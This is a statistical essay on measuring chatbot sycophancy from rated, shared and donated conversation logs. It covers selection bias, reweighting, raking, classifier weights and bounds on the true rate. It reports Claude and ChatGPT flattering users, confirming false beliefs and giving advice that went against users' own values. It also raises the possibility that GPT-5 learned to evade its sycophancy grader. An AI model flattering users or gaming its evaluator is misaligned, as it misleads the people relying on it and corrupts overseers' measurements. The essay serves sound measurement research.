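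Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up, as were those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret.

Searching only the thumbs-down conversations would therefore probably underestimate sycophancy. Suppose 9% of rated conversations are sycophantic, and users give a thumbs up to 80% of those and 60% of the others. The sycophancy rate would be 11.7% among thumbs-up conversations and 4.7% among thumbs-down ones. Combining both groups would restore the 9%, but only for rated conversations. The approval figures don't show whether users are more likely to rate sycophantic conversations than others.

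For *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft's researchers drew about 100,000 Bing Copilot conversations at random from all US conversations and another 100,000 from those with at least one rating. They did most of their analysis on the random sample because the rated one might have "strong selection bias", and they used the rated one only to study what users liked.

In the guidance study, Anthropic also used rated conversations to test its newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It selected conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, gave each new model part of them as if it had written the earlier replies, and graded the model's next reply. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said.

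On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. Neither rate is an estimate of prevalence, because the test included only conversations that someone had rated and in which an earlier model had failed. The reduction in everyday use could be smaller if the new model improved most on the kinds of conversation Anthropic chose for the test, or larger if ordinary conversations are easier for it because they don't start with sycophantic replies.

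### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that, in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. The comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

Companies normally assign users to the two versions in an A/B test at random. If OpenAI did so here, differences between the users can't explain the fall. Such differences could explain a change between public collections from different years.

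OpenAI reported that the rate of sycophantic replies to free users fell by 69% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but it did not publish the rates themselves. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 6.2%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

We also can't tell which group received sycophantic replies more often from GPT-5. If the GPT-4o rates were 4% among free users and 8% among paid users, the GPT-5 rates would be 1.2% and 2%, so paid users would still have the higher rate despite the larger fall.

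The GPT-5 system card gives absolute scores for a different test, in which the models answered a fixed set of prompts. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 0.040. The prompts resembled real traffic, but OpenAI chose ones that could draw a bad reply, so GPT-4o's score doesn't mean that 14.5% of its everyday replies were sycophantic.

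Sycophancy fell by similar amounts in both tests, which makes a real improvement more likely. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 by scoring its replies for sycophancy and rewarding the less sycophantic ones. If OpenAI scored the tests in a similar way, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that method detects, and other kinds of sycophancy may have fallen less.

Even if OpenAI published its levels, they wouldn't be directly comparable with Anthropic's 9%, because OpenAI counted replies and Anthropic counted conversations.

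### What outsiders can and can't check

In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' reports on chatbot use: "There is no independent source to corroborate it". Readers can check a company's arithmetic and its description of the method, but they can't relabel the conversations using a different definition of sycophancy or find out whether the company measured rates it chose not to publish.

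Privacy is a good reason not to release private conversations. Microsoft published job-related statistics from its Copilot samples but couldn't release the conversations for legal and privacy reasons. OpenAI publishes only aggregated data through Signals, its programme for sharing usage statistics.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each team designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Claude answered the team's questions about each conversation, and the team received only totals and descriptions of clusters. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no control over what the teams published.

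A team could use the same arrangement to measure sycophancy. One sample question in the appendix asks whether Claude "pushes back on the user at any point". Counting Claude's answers to multiple-choice questions like this avoids the problems with clusters. The team would need to include a "nothing notable" option, because Claude tends to find a fault in every conversation if the wording implies there is one.

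The teams could not read the Claude conversations to check the answers, so they tried out their questions on WildChat, which they could read. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's tool, had already found large differences between WildChat and Claude's traffic. A sycophancy grader tested only on WildChat could fail in the same way.

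The pilot covered people on Anthropic's free and individual paid plans, but not business customers or software that uses Claude through the API. METR's sample came only from users of the coding tool Claude Code who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. If people who refuse discuss more private matters, excluding them from a sycophancy study would probably lower the measured rate.

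In each study, Anthropic removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters, which covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, mostly because the clusters described ways around its safeguards. It also withheld all the results for one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. Outsiders can't confirm this because they don't have access to the conversations.

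A series of such studies could still show sycophancy changing when Claude's behaviour had stayed the same. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), a study of AI use in different occupations, warns that changes in Anthropic's figures partly reflect who has joined the platform. Suppose the share of guidance conversations about relationships rose from 12% to 20%, while the sycophancy rate stayed at 25% for those conversations and about 7% for the rest. The overall rate for guidance conversations would rise from 9% to 10.4%.

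### The AI Observatory and a filter that removes 48%

Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines public data to give an independent picture of chatbot use. Its dataset contains 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, with 85,633 pairs of prompts and replies from 2023 to 2025. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) summarises the project's paper, *The AI Observatory*, and lists its seven sources: WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, Chatbot Arena, ShareGPT, AI Archive, shared Grok conversations and the National Internet Observatory. All the users consented to the collection of their conversations.

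The team applied the rule Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and the economy. The rule would remove 48% of the Observatory's conversations. Health or relationships came up in 44.2% of the removed conversations, compared with 31.2% "in Anthropic's analysis", a phrase that probably refers to the conversations the rule would keep. For sexual content, the figures were 16.7% and 2.4%.

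How much removing almost half the data changes a sycophancy estimate depends on how much the removed conversations differ from the rest. If the 31.2% figure for health and relationships refers to the conversations kept, those topics came up in about 37% of the full collection. If conversations on those topics are sycophantic 45% of the time and all others 5% of the time, as in the running example, the rule would lower the measured rate from 20% to 17.5%. The reduction would be larger if the removed conversations about health and relationships were also more sycophantic than those kept on the same topics.

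Anthropic did not use this rule in the guidance study, which looked specifically for personal conversations. Sharma and colleagues did not use it either, although they screened out purely technical exchanges. The 48% therefore doesn't mean that either study ignored half of Claude's traffic, but it does show why an Economic Index report would be a poor source for the share of people who ask Claude about their relationships. Anthropic told Guo that each of its reports addresses the specific questions of the team that produced it.

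Company reports can also mislead readers by leaving out subjects. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of WildChat, notes that recent reports by two AI companies don't mention erotic content. Readers can't tell whether such conversations were rare, a filter removed them, or the companies chose not to discuss them.

The Observatory can't supply the missing rates for ordinary traffic, because it has the same selection effects as its seven sources. It is more useful for testing filters. The team has released its labels for 145 features of the conversations, so researchers can apply a company's published rule and see what it removes. To see how a filter changes estimates of sycophancy, they could grade all the conversations, then compare the rate before and after filtering.

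## Reweighting a skewed collection to match a wider population

If a collection has too many conversations about relationships, researchers can give each one less weight. Statisticians call this post-stratification. They sort a sample into groups, then weight the groups so that their shares match known shares in the target population. The method requires only group totals for that population, whereas weighting donors by their chance of donating requires information about the people who declined.

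### How the weights work

Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations that Anthropic sampled and had a sycophancy rate of 25%, compared with 9% overall. The average rate for all other subjects is therefore (9% − 0.12 × 25%) / 0.88, or 6.8%.

Suppose a public collection contains 1,000 guidance conversations, of which 400 are about relationships, and the sycophancy rate within each group is the same as in Claude's traffic. About 100 of the relationship conversations and 41 of the other 600 would be sycophantic, so the measured rate would be 14.1%. Each group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the collection.

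| Subject | Share of collection | Share of target | Weight | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 40% | 12% | 0.30 | 25% |
| Everything else | 60% | 88% | 1.47 | 6.8% |

After weighting, the 100 sycophantic conversations about relationships count as 30, and the 41 sycophantic conversations about other topics count as 60. That makes 90 in 1,000, which brings the rate back to 9%.

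OpenAI applies the same method to the sample behind Signals, its published usage statistics. Changes in its logging system affected how many messages it sampled on different days, so it weights the messages, by no more than 1.5, to give each day its true share of the month's traffic.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses post-stratification to estimate how many web pages contain AI-written text. It lists a known population as the method's first assumption and notes that the choice of target population determines which question the estimate answers. The 12% in the example describes people who asked Claude for guidance, so the restored 9% also describes them, not ChatGPT's users.

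Researchers must also assume that collected and uncollected conversations in the same group have the same rate of sycophancy. In the earlier formula, this means the selection ratio is 1 within each group. The assumption can hold even if people share relationship conversations far more often than others, as long as flattery doesn't affect which relationship conversations they share.

### When people share the flattering conversations

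The next table shows what happens when that assumption fails. Each selection ratio compares sycophantic conversations with others on the same subject. The true rate is 9% in every row.

| Relationship share of collection | Selection ratio, relationships | Selection ratio, other subjects | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| 40% | 3 | 1 | 24.1% | 12.0% |
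| 40% | 3 | 3 | 30.8% | 21.8% |
| 4% | 2 | 1 | 8.1% | 10.8% |

In the second row, flattering relationship conversations are three times as likely to be shared, so half of those collected are sycophantic instead of a quarter. Weighting removes most of the error but still leaves the estimate a third too high. In the last row, weighting makes the estimate worse, because the shortage of relationship conversations had partly offset the preference for sharing flattering ones, and weighting corrects only the shortage.

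Dividing conversations into smaller groups can help if the groups reflect why people share them. For example, if people mostly share conversations about quarrels, and those are more sycophantic than conversations about dating, researchers can weight the two topics separately. But they can't weight by flattery itself, because the share of flattering conversations in the wider population is what they are trying to estimate.

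### Where the target shares can come from

The most current source for ChatGPT is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and breaks them down by topic, work use, age group and subscription plan. The documentation for the first release describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month.

The population behind Signals leaves out business accounts, the coding tool Codex, and people who gave OpenAI an age under 18 or opted out of having their data used for training. Weighting to Signals can't correct for the absence of these groups, even if a collection includes some of them.

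OpenAI's 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, sorts messages into finer topics and puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the paper as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations. But the paper's shares can go out of date. According to the abstract on The Living Library, a research blog, messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use over the period studied.

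Researchers can weight people who donate their chat histories by age, sex or country, using surveys that estimate each group's share of users. Two thirds of the donors in the four-country study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella were men. If men's conversations had a sycophancy rate of 7% and women's 11%, the overall rate in such a group would be 8.3%, and weighting it to an even split would give 9%. Surveys are less reliable for topics, because respondents have to remember what they talked about.

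The mix of tasks on one company's chatbot may not match the mix on another's. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude conversations in February 2026, and describes Claude use as more technical than consumer use of ChatGPT. A collection such as ShareChat, which covers five platforms, would need a separate target mix for each platform.

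### When categories and units do not match

Weighting works only if the collection and the published totals use the same categories. Suh and Chang used the AI Observatory's labels and found "Health & Relationships" in 37.3% of conversations from the older WildChat release. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection, because the Observatory's category is broader and one conversation can have several labels. Anthropic, by contrast, assigned each guidance conversation to its most prominent subject.

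Researchers can avoid much of this problem by relabelling their collection with the publisher's instructions, which OpenAI has released. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's scheme to classify 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat and found that a majority were work-related, unlike ChatGPT use overall. But the paper describes work as including academic and other productivity-oriented requests, while under OpenAI's instructions a message is work-related if it is likely to be part of work or employment. If the two classifiers label a student's essay differently, some of the gap in work-related use comes from the definitions.

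OpenAI counts a message as "expressing" if it neither seeks information nor asks for a task to be done. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead required the message to share emotions, statements or reflections, and put the remainder under "other". One of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that nearly all also contained a request. OpenAI's figures may therefore count someone who describes a troubled relationship and then asks what to do under "asking", so the published share of "expressing" is a poor guide to how many people want personal advice.

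Weighting by broad categories can leave imbalances within those categories uncorrected. Signals puts relationships under "self-expression", along with small talk and role play. Suppose relationships make up half of that category in ChatGPT's traffic but a tenth of it in a collection, and that the sycophancy rate is 25% for relationships and 5% for the rest. The category's true rate would be 15%, but its rate in the collection would be 7%. Giving self-expression its correct overall share would not fix this error.

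The units can also differ, since Signals counts messages and many studies of sycophancy count conversations. If relationship conversations have twice as many messages as others, their 1.9% of messages comes from only about 1% of conversations. Using 1.9% as the target would give them about twice the weight they should have. The simplest remedy is to label individual messages and estimate the share of replies that are sycophantic.

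### Adjusting to several totals by raking

Published totals rarely cover every combination of traits. Signals has tables of topic by age group and of topic by work use, but none that combines all three. With raking, researchers can still use several sets of totals. They adjust the weights to match the first set, then the second, which slightly disturbs the match to the first, and repeat until both fit.

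Suppose 60% of the conversations in a donated collection are work-related and 60% come from people under 35, while the wider population's figures are 30% and 50%. In the collection, people under 35 wrote two thirds of the work conversations and half of the others.

| Step | Work-related | From people under 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 60% | 60% |
| Match work use | 30% | 55% |
| Match age | 29.3% | 50% |
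| Match work use again | 30% | 50.1% |

After a few more rounds, both totals match almost exactly. But raking doesn't correct the relationship between age and work use. In this collection, the odds that a conversation is about work are twice as high for people under 35 as for older people, both before and after raking. If older people in the target population use ChatGPT for work as often as younger people do, the weights for the four combinations will be wrong even though every published total matches. Researchers should therefore use a table that breaks down work use by age where one exists.

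Many collections also lack the traits needed for raking. WildChat has the date of each conversation but not the user's age. *RAW* (2026), a study of how deployed models refuse requests, notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M was released without dates or user identifiers, so nobody can adjust it by month or limit the influence of heavy users.

### Collections remain distinguishable after matching

Weighting by topic would be more convincing if conversations on the same topics were otherwise alike. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) tested this by training classifiers to recognise which collection a conversation came from. The collections were both WildChat releases, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2025 collection from Chatbot Arena, ShareChat, ShareGPT and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic paid crowdworkers to have with its models.

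They made the task harder by removing obvious clues. They kept only English conversations and dropped duplicates and common prompt templates. They also deleted markers such as the placeholders for names, which appear in 28.2% of LMSYS conversations. They hid every chatbot reply, leaving the classifier only the users' messages and the order of the turns. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, converted this text into numbers, and they trained a simple statistical model on 40,000 conversations per collection to predict the source.

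On new conversations, the classifier picked the correct source out of seven 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. It correctly identified 86% of the HH-RLHF conversations but only 25.7% of those from the newer WildChat release, which it most often mislabelled as the older release. When choosing only between ShareChat and ShareGPT, it was right 86.8% of the time, although users had published both sets themselves.

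Most of the information that distinguished the collections was in the user's first message. In a test of identifying which of three collections a conversation came from, accuracy was 72.5% with all of the user's messages and 68.8% with only the first. With only the number of turns and words, accuracy was 38.8%, little better than the 33.3% expected by chance.

Suh and Chang then tested whether familiar categories could explain the differences. For three pairs of collections, they selected subsets of equal size with the same number of conversations in each category of function (what users wanted the chatbot to do), topic, and user follow-up. They also matched the average number of turns and length of users' messages. They trained new classifiers on the matched subsets, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

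| Pair | Accuracy before matching | Accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| WildChat and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |

Matching on all these features removed only 3 to 6 points of accuracy, so a researcher who weights WildChat to match ChatGPT's topics can't assume the result resembles ChatGPT's traffic in other ways. Some of the remaining difference may come from combinations of features. Two subsets can contain equal amounts of health talk and advice-seeking but differ in how often people seek advice about health. Weighting by combinations might reduce that part of the difference, if someone published the totals for each combination.

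### Why different text need not mean different sycophancy

The classifier may rely on features that have nothing to do with sycophancy. If users of one site wrote "pls" and users of another wrote "please", the classifier could separate the two groups perfectly even if both received flattering replies equally often.

How much two collections differ in sycophancy depends on how strongly the pattern that distinguishes them is linked to sycophancy. Suppose a classifier identifies which collection a conversation came from with 75% accuracy for each, using a pattern found in 75% of conversations in one and 25% in the other. If the sycophancy rate is 10% in conversations with the pattern and 8% in those without it, the collections' overall rates are 9.5% and 8.5%. If the rates with and without the pattern are 20% and 5%, the overall rates are 16.3% and 8.8%, even though the classifier's accuracy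 is the same.

Similar text also doesn't guarantee similar rates of sycophancy. The two WildChat releases were the hardest pair to separate, at 62.8%, but the newer one includes replies from newer models, which may be more or less sycophantic. A direct test would have one model answer the opening requests in both matched subsets, grade its replies for sycophancy and compare the rates. A large gap would show that the remaining differences between users matter for sycophancy.

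### Weights from a classifier

A classifier can also supply weights directly. Researchers train it on equal numbers of conversations from the target and the collection, and it gives each collected conversation a score s, the estimated probability that it came from the target. The weight is

w = s / (1 − s)

The weight estimates how common such conversations are in the target relative to the collection. In the first example, relationship conversations make up 12% of the target and 40% of the collection. A classifier that knew only the topic would give them a score of 12 / (12 + 40), or 0.23, and a weight of 12 / 40, or 0.3, which is the same weight that post-stratification gave them. A classifier that reads the whole text can also use wording and details that a list of topics leaves out.

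Suh and Chang found evidence that such scores capture most of what the categories describe. When they selected subsets with matching scores, without using the category labels, the differences in categories shrank for every pair of collections. They measured the differences by total variation distance, which is zero for identical distributions. For function, the distance between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT fell from 13.05 to 1.57 points, close to the 1.27 expected between random halves of the same collection. Matching on categories, by contrast, had left most of the difference in text.

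They also used the s / (1 − s) formula to choose training data for models that imitate chatbot users. Models trained on the chosen conversations predicted what the target's users wrote better than models trained on the same number of random conversations. This work did not test whether the weights corrected estimates of sycophancy or of any other behaviour in the replies. The weighting also still relies on a narrower form of the within-group assumption, which is that among conversations with the same score, those in the collection are as sycophantic as those in the target.

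The classifier's input should exclude artefacts of data preparation. Restoring the deleted markers raised accuracy in the three-way test from 72.5% to 78.7%. A classifier that relied on name placeholders would give conversations containing them almost no weight, even if people in the target population often mention names. Including the chatbot's replies raised accuracy to 94.2%, probably because the classifier could then identify the model.

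### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

In the relationship example, 400 conversations have a weight of 0.3 and 600 have a weight of 1.47. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,327, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,327, or about 754. Weighting reduces the effective sample size by about a quarter, which is worth accepting to remove a 5-point error.

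Extreme weights reduce the effective sample size much more. If nine conversations each have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 11, the effective sample size is 20² / 130, or about 3. The tenth conversation carries 55% of the total weight, so the estimated rate depends mainly on whether the reply in that conversation was sycophantic.

Classifier weights can easily become this extreme. A score of 0.9 gives a weight of 9 and a score of 0.99 gives 99, so a small error in a high score can change the weight greatly. The better a classifier can separate two collections, the more scores lie near 0 or 1. Researchers often cap the weights to limit the influence of extreme values. Capping the weight of 11 at 5 would raise the effective size from 3 to nearly 6, but would leave part of the original imbalance uncorrected.

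The formula measures only random error, not selection within groups. It also treats conversations as independent, even if one person wrote many of them.

### Outsiders lack the company's text

Researchers need the text of ordinary conversations to train a classifier for ordinary ChatGPT or Claude traffic, and companies don't release it. Outsiders could use donated histories as the target instead, but the weighted collection would then resemble the donors' conversations and have the same selection effects. A company could also train the classifier itself and publish only the scores for WildChat, which is already public.

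OpenAI has compared WildChat with its own traffic without reweighting the WildChat conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took 100,000 random WildChat conversations for each of three GPT-5 models and had the model write a new final reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in ChatGPT after release. The WildChat estimates were too high or too low by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations.

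An error by a factor of 2.44 would turn a true rate of 9% into 3.7% or 22%. The error for sycophancy is unknown, because sycophancy was not among the 20 categories, most of which occurred in well under 1% of replies. The comparison suggests that WildChat's unusual conversations explain only part of the error, since estimates from ChatGPT's own traffic were still off by a factor of 1.75. OpenAI could measure how much reweighting helps by applying classifier weights to the WildChat conversations and checking how far the error falls from 2.44 towards 1.75.

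### What no weight can supply

Reweighting only changes how much each conversation in the collection counts. If the target population includes a kind of conversation that the collection lacks entirely, reweighting cannot add it. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap.

Researchers can partly make up for models missing from a collection by generating new replies with those models, as Williams and colleagues did. But in a long conversation, the earlier replies still come from the old model.

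Reweighting is harder when the collection has no conversations that use a chatbot's memory of the user. Suppose half the conversations in the target population use memory and have a sycophancy rate of 13%, while the rate in the other half is 5%. The true average is 9%, but a collection from a chatbot without memory would show 5% however researchers weighted it. A classifier given only users' messages might not detect the problem, because people may ask the same questions with and without memory.

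The same applies to missing users. InVivoGPT includes only four people aged 65 or older. Weighting them up to a tenth of the total would make the age distribution look right, but a tenth of the estimate would then depend on four people's habits. The drop in effective sample size would at least signal this problem. But when a group is missing altogether and nobody has recorded the trait that defines it, such as being too private to ever share a conversation, the weights can look normal.

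## Bounding the true rate when the selection is unknown

When researchers have no reliable weights, they can still calculate the lowest and highest true rates that fit their data. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. The range is very wide if researchers assume nothing about the conversations they didn't collect, and it narrows as they add assumptions.

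### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose a collection holds a share f of the population's conversations and has a sycophancy rate of q. Its sycophantic conversations make up fq of the population. The uncollected conversations make up 1 − f, and anything from none to all of them could be sycophantic. The true rate therefore lies between two values, which Manski (2003) derives in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*:

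lowest = fq

highest = fq + (1 − f)

If f and q are both 20%, the true rate is between 4% and 84%.

The width of this interval is 1 − f, whatever the observed rate. To narrow it to 10 percentage points, researchers would need 90% of all conversations. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to figures that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite. If each user had only one conversation a week, they would have about 3 billion a month. If researchers had a million of those conversations and observed a rate of 30%, the true rate could be anywhere between 0.01% and 99.98%.

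Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By 6 April 2020, only about 1.7% of people in New York had taken a test. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated that without assumptions about untested people, the interval for the infection rate was more than 98 percentage points wide.

Stronger assumptions give narrower intervals but are harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Adding assumptions one at a time and giving the interval at each step lets readers stop at the last assumption they accept.

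### Assuming only the direction of selection

Manski and Molinari next assumed that untested people were no more likely to have had the virus than tested people. This was easy to defend, because most places required symptoms or contact with a known case before testing anyone.

For chat logs, the equivalent assumption is that sycophantic conversations are at least as likely as others to enter the collection (r ≥ 1). The sycophancy rate among uncollected conversations is then no higher than the observed rate, q, so q is an upper bound on the true rate. In the example where f and q are both 20%, the interval shrinks from 4–84% to 4–20%. If the collection holds a million conversations out of billions and the observed rate is 30%, the interval runs from almost zero to 30%.

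The assumption is most plausible when people contribute conversations because something went wrong, as they did for Moore and colleagues. It may also hold for the Reddit screenshots in *Illusions of Intimacy*, which overrepresent extreme and "boundary-pushing" exchanges. But an extreme exchange isn't always sycophantic, since the chatbot might instead be hostile or sexually explicit.

The assumption is doubtful for public links because no rule like the one for COVID tests determines which conversations people share. It can fail even if people prefer to share flattering replies. In the running example, if people are a third as likely to share advice as other subjects, they have to be about 1.4 times as likely to share a flattering reply as another reply on the same subject before the observed rate matches the true 9%. If the preference is weaker, the observed rate is below the true rate and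 so is not an upper bound.

For WildChat, the opposite assumption, that r is at most 1, may be more reasonable, because its short conversations and automated requests probably lower the observed rate. The observed rate is then a lower bound on the true rate, but the upper bound stays close to 100%.

### Assuming a range for the selection ratio

Researchers who can't defend a direction can assume a range for r that extends below and above 1. The earlier formula for the observed rate has a simple form in terms of odds, which are the number of sycophantic conversations divided by the number of others:

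observed odds = r × true odds

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = q / (q + r(1 − q))

If q is 30% and r is 3, the true rate is 0.3 / (0.3 + 2.1), or 12.5%. If r is 1/3, it is 56%. A researcher who believes that r lies between these values can report that the true rate is between 12.5% and 56%.

| Assumed range of r | Observed rate 9% | Observed rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 to 1.5 | 6.2–12.9% | 22.2–39.1% |
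| 1/2 to 2 | 4.7–16.5% | 17.6–46.2% |
| 1/3 to 3 | 3.2–22.9% | 12.5–56.3% |
| 1/10 to 10 | 1.0–49.7% | 4.1–81.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 3.2–9.0% | 12.5–30.0% |

These ranges are not confidence intervals, and the middle is no more likely than the ends unless researchers have evidence that some values of r are more likely than others. Random error widens the ranges further. With 1,000 independent conversations and an observed rate of 30%, the margin of error is about ±2.8 points, which would widen the interval for r between 1/3 and 3 from 12.5–56% to roughly 11–59%. Collecting a million conversations would remove almost all of this extra width but would not narrow the original interval.

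The closest published method comes from epidemiology. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, assumes a range for the factor by which infection multiplies a person's odds of being tested. When only a tiny share of the population is tested and the test is always right, his formula is the same as the one above. He suggests allowing factors below 1 where testing carries a stigma, since infected people may then avoid it. Embarrassment could similarly keep people from sharing some conversations.

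### Limits on each conversation's chance of selection

In *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, Aronow and Lee (2013) put limits on each unit's selection probability. They applied the method to used needles from a syringe programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

A researcher might assume that no conversation is more than three times as likely as any other to enter a collection of chat logs. Each collected conversation then gets a weight between 1 and 3, with larger weights for those that were less likely to enter. Suppose 30 of 100 collected conversations are sycophantic. The estimated rate is highest when those 30 have a weight of 3 and the other 70 have a weight of 1, which gives 90/160, or 56%. Reversing the weights gives the lowest estimate, 30/240, or 12.5%.

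This is the same interval as for r between 1/3 and 3, but it requires a stronger assumption. Some people never share a link, so their conversations have no chance of entering a shared-link corpus, and no finite limit on the weights can be correct. A range for r allows for such people because r depends only on the average chances that sycophantic and other conversations enter the corpus.

Aronow and Lee's method is more useful for graded scores. If five conversations score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for sycophancy, their unweighted average is 3. With weights between 1 and 3, the highest possible average is 3.67, when the top two scores get weight 3 and the others weight 1. The lowest is 2.33.

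*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (2017) adds assumptions about the distribution of outcomes in the population, such as symmetry, to narrow these intervals. This could help with graded sycophancy scores, but the distribution of a yes-or-no label has no comparable shape.

In *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found that Aronow and Lee's intervals were often implausibly wide. They show how to narrow these intervals using facts about the population, such as the response rate or the average of a known trait, and how to add confidence intervals. Their main example is UK Biobank, a health study whose more than 500,000 participants differ from the British public in education, health and age.

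Knowing each topic's share of the target population can help in a similar way. In the reweighting example, relationships made up 40% of the collection but 12% of the target, and the sycophancy rates were 25% for relationships and 6.8% for other topics. If r is between 1/2 and 2 within each group, the true rate is 14.3–40% for relationships and 3.5–12.7% for other topics. Weighting these ranges by the target's proportions gives an overall rate of 4.8–16%. Applying the same range of r to the unweighted rate of 14.1% gives 7.6–24.7%, which is wider and doesn't correct for the excess of relationship conversations.

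Another approach limits the gap between the averages of the sampled cases and the rest. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) calls this limit K. If f and q are both 20% and K is 10 points, the uncollected conversations have a rate between 10% and 30%, so the true rate is between 12% and 28%. For a random sample of known size, researchers can calculate the probability that the gap is no larger than K. They can't do this for conversations that users chose to share, so they need other evidence to justify K.

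### Allowing for labelling errors

These calculations treat q as the true sycophancy rate in the collection, but a language model usually assigns the labels and may get some wrong. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without outside evidence of the model's accuracy, its labels are compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%. Agreement between several models doesn't solve the problem, because they may make the same mistakes.

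Researchers can bound the rate in the collection by having people check some of the model's labels. Suppose those checks show that the model flags at least 80% of sycophantic conversations and leaves at least 95% of the others unflagged. If it flags 30% of the collection, the highest possible rate is 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%, which occurs if the model missed a fifth of the sycophantic conversations and flagged no others. The lowest is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.95, or 26.3%, which occurs if it flagged every sycophantic conversation and 5% of the rest.

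The adjustment for selection has to be applied to both ends of the range that labeling error allows. With r between 1/3 and 3, the true rate in the population is then between 10.6% and 64.3%, compared with 12.5% to 56% when labeling error is ignored. The labeling model's accuracy must be measured on the same kind of conversations as those in the sample, since a model may label coding requests more accurately than marital quarrels.

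How researchers express their assumption about accuracy can matter as much as selection. Manski and Molinari assumed that 10–40% of people with a negative COVID test had the virus. In an example of Stoye's where 10% of tests were positive, that assumption allows an infection rate among tested people as high as 46%. Stoye instead assumed that the test caught at least 70% of infections, which lowers the maximum to 14%. Researchers estimating sycophancy should likewise check whether their assumptions about missed cases imply a believable detection rate.

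### Measuring the selection ratio in donated accounts

Researchers could partly replace guesses about r with evidence by comparing the shared and unshared conversations in donated ChatGPT histories. A personal export lists the ID of each shared conversation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, so researchers can find those conversations in the donated history.

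Suppose donors supply 100,000 conversations, of which 9,000 are sycophantic. They shared 90 of the sycophantic ones (1%) and 455 of the others (0.5%), so r is 2. To save work, researchers could label all 545 shared conversations and a random 2,000 of the unshared ones, then divide the odds of sycophancy in the shared group by the odds in the unshared group. Because people share so few conversations, the result is almost exactly r. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.6 if the conversations were independent, and would be wider if a few people did most of the sharing.

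No published study appears to have made this comparison. Neither *Bowling with ChatGPT* nor *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory using 80 of the same donors, reports results from the lists. Other teams that collected complete exports could check whether they still have the file.

Researchers should calculate r both within each account and across all accounts. Suppose half of all conversations belong to people who get sycophantic replies 15% of the time and share 1% of their conversations. The other half belong to people who get them 3% of the time and share 0.1%. If nobody considers flattery when choosing what to share, r is 1 within each account. Across all accounts it is about 1.6, because the people who share most also receive the most sycophancy. Researchers need the ratio across accounts to correct a public collection, and the ratio within accounts to see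 how much of the selection comes from people's choice of which conversations to share.

A link from a personal account shows the conversation as it was when the user created or last updated the link, and people can also share a single reply, so researchers should open the links in the export to see which messages they cover. The export probably omits links that donors have deleted, and it can't record screenshots.

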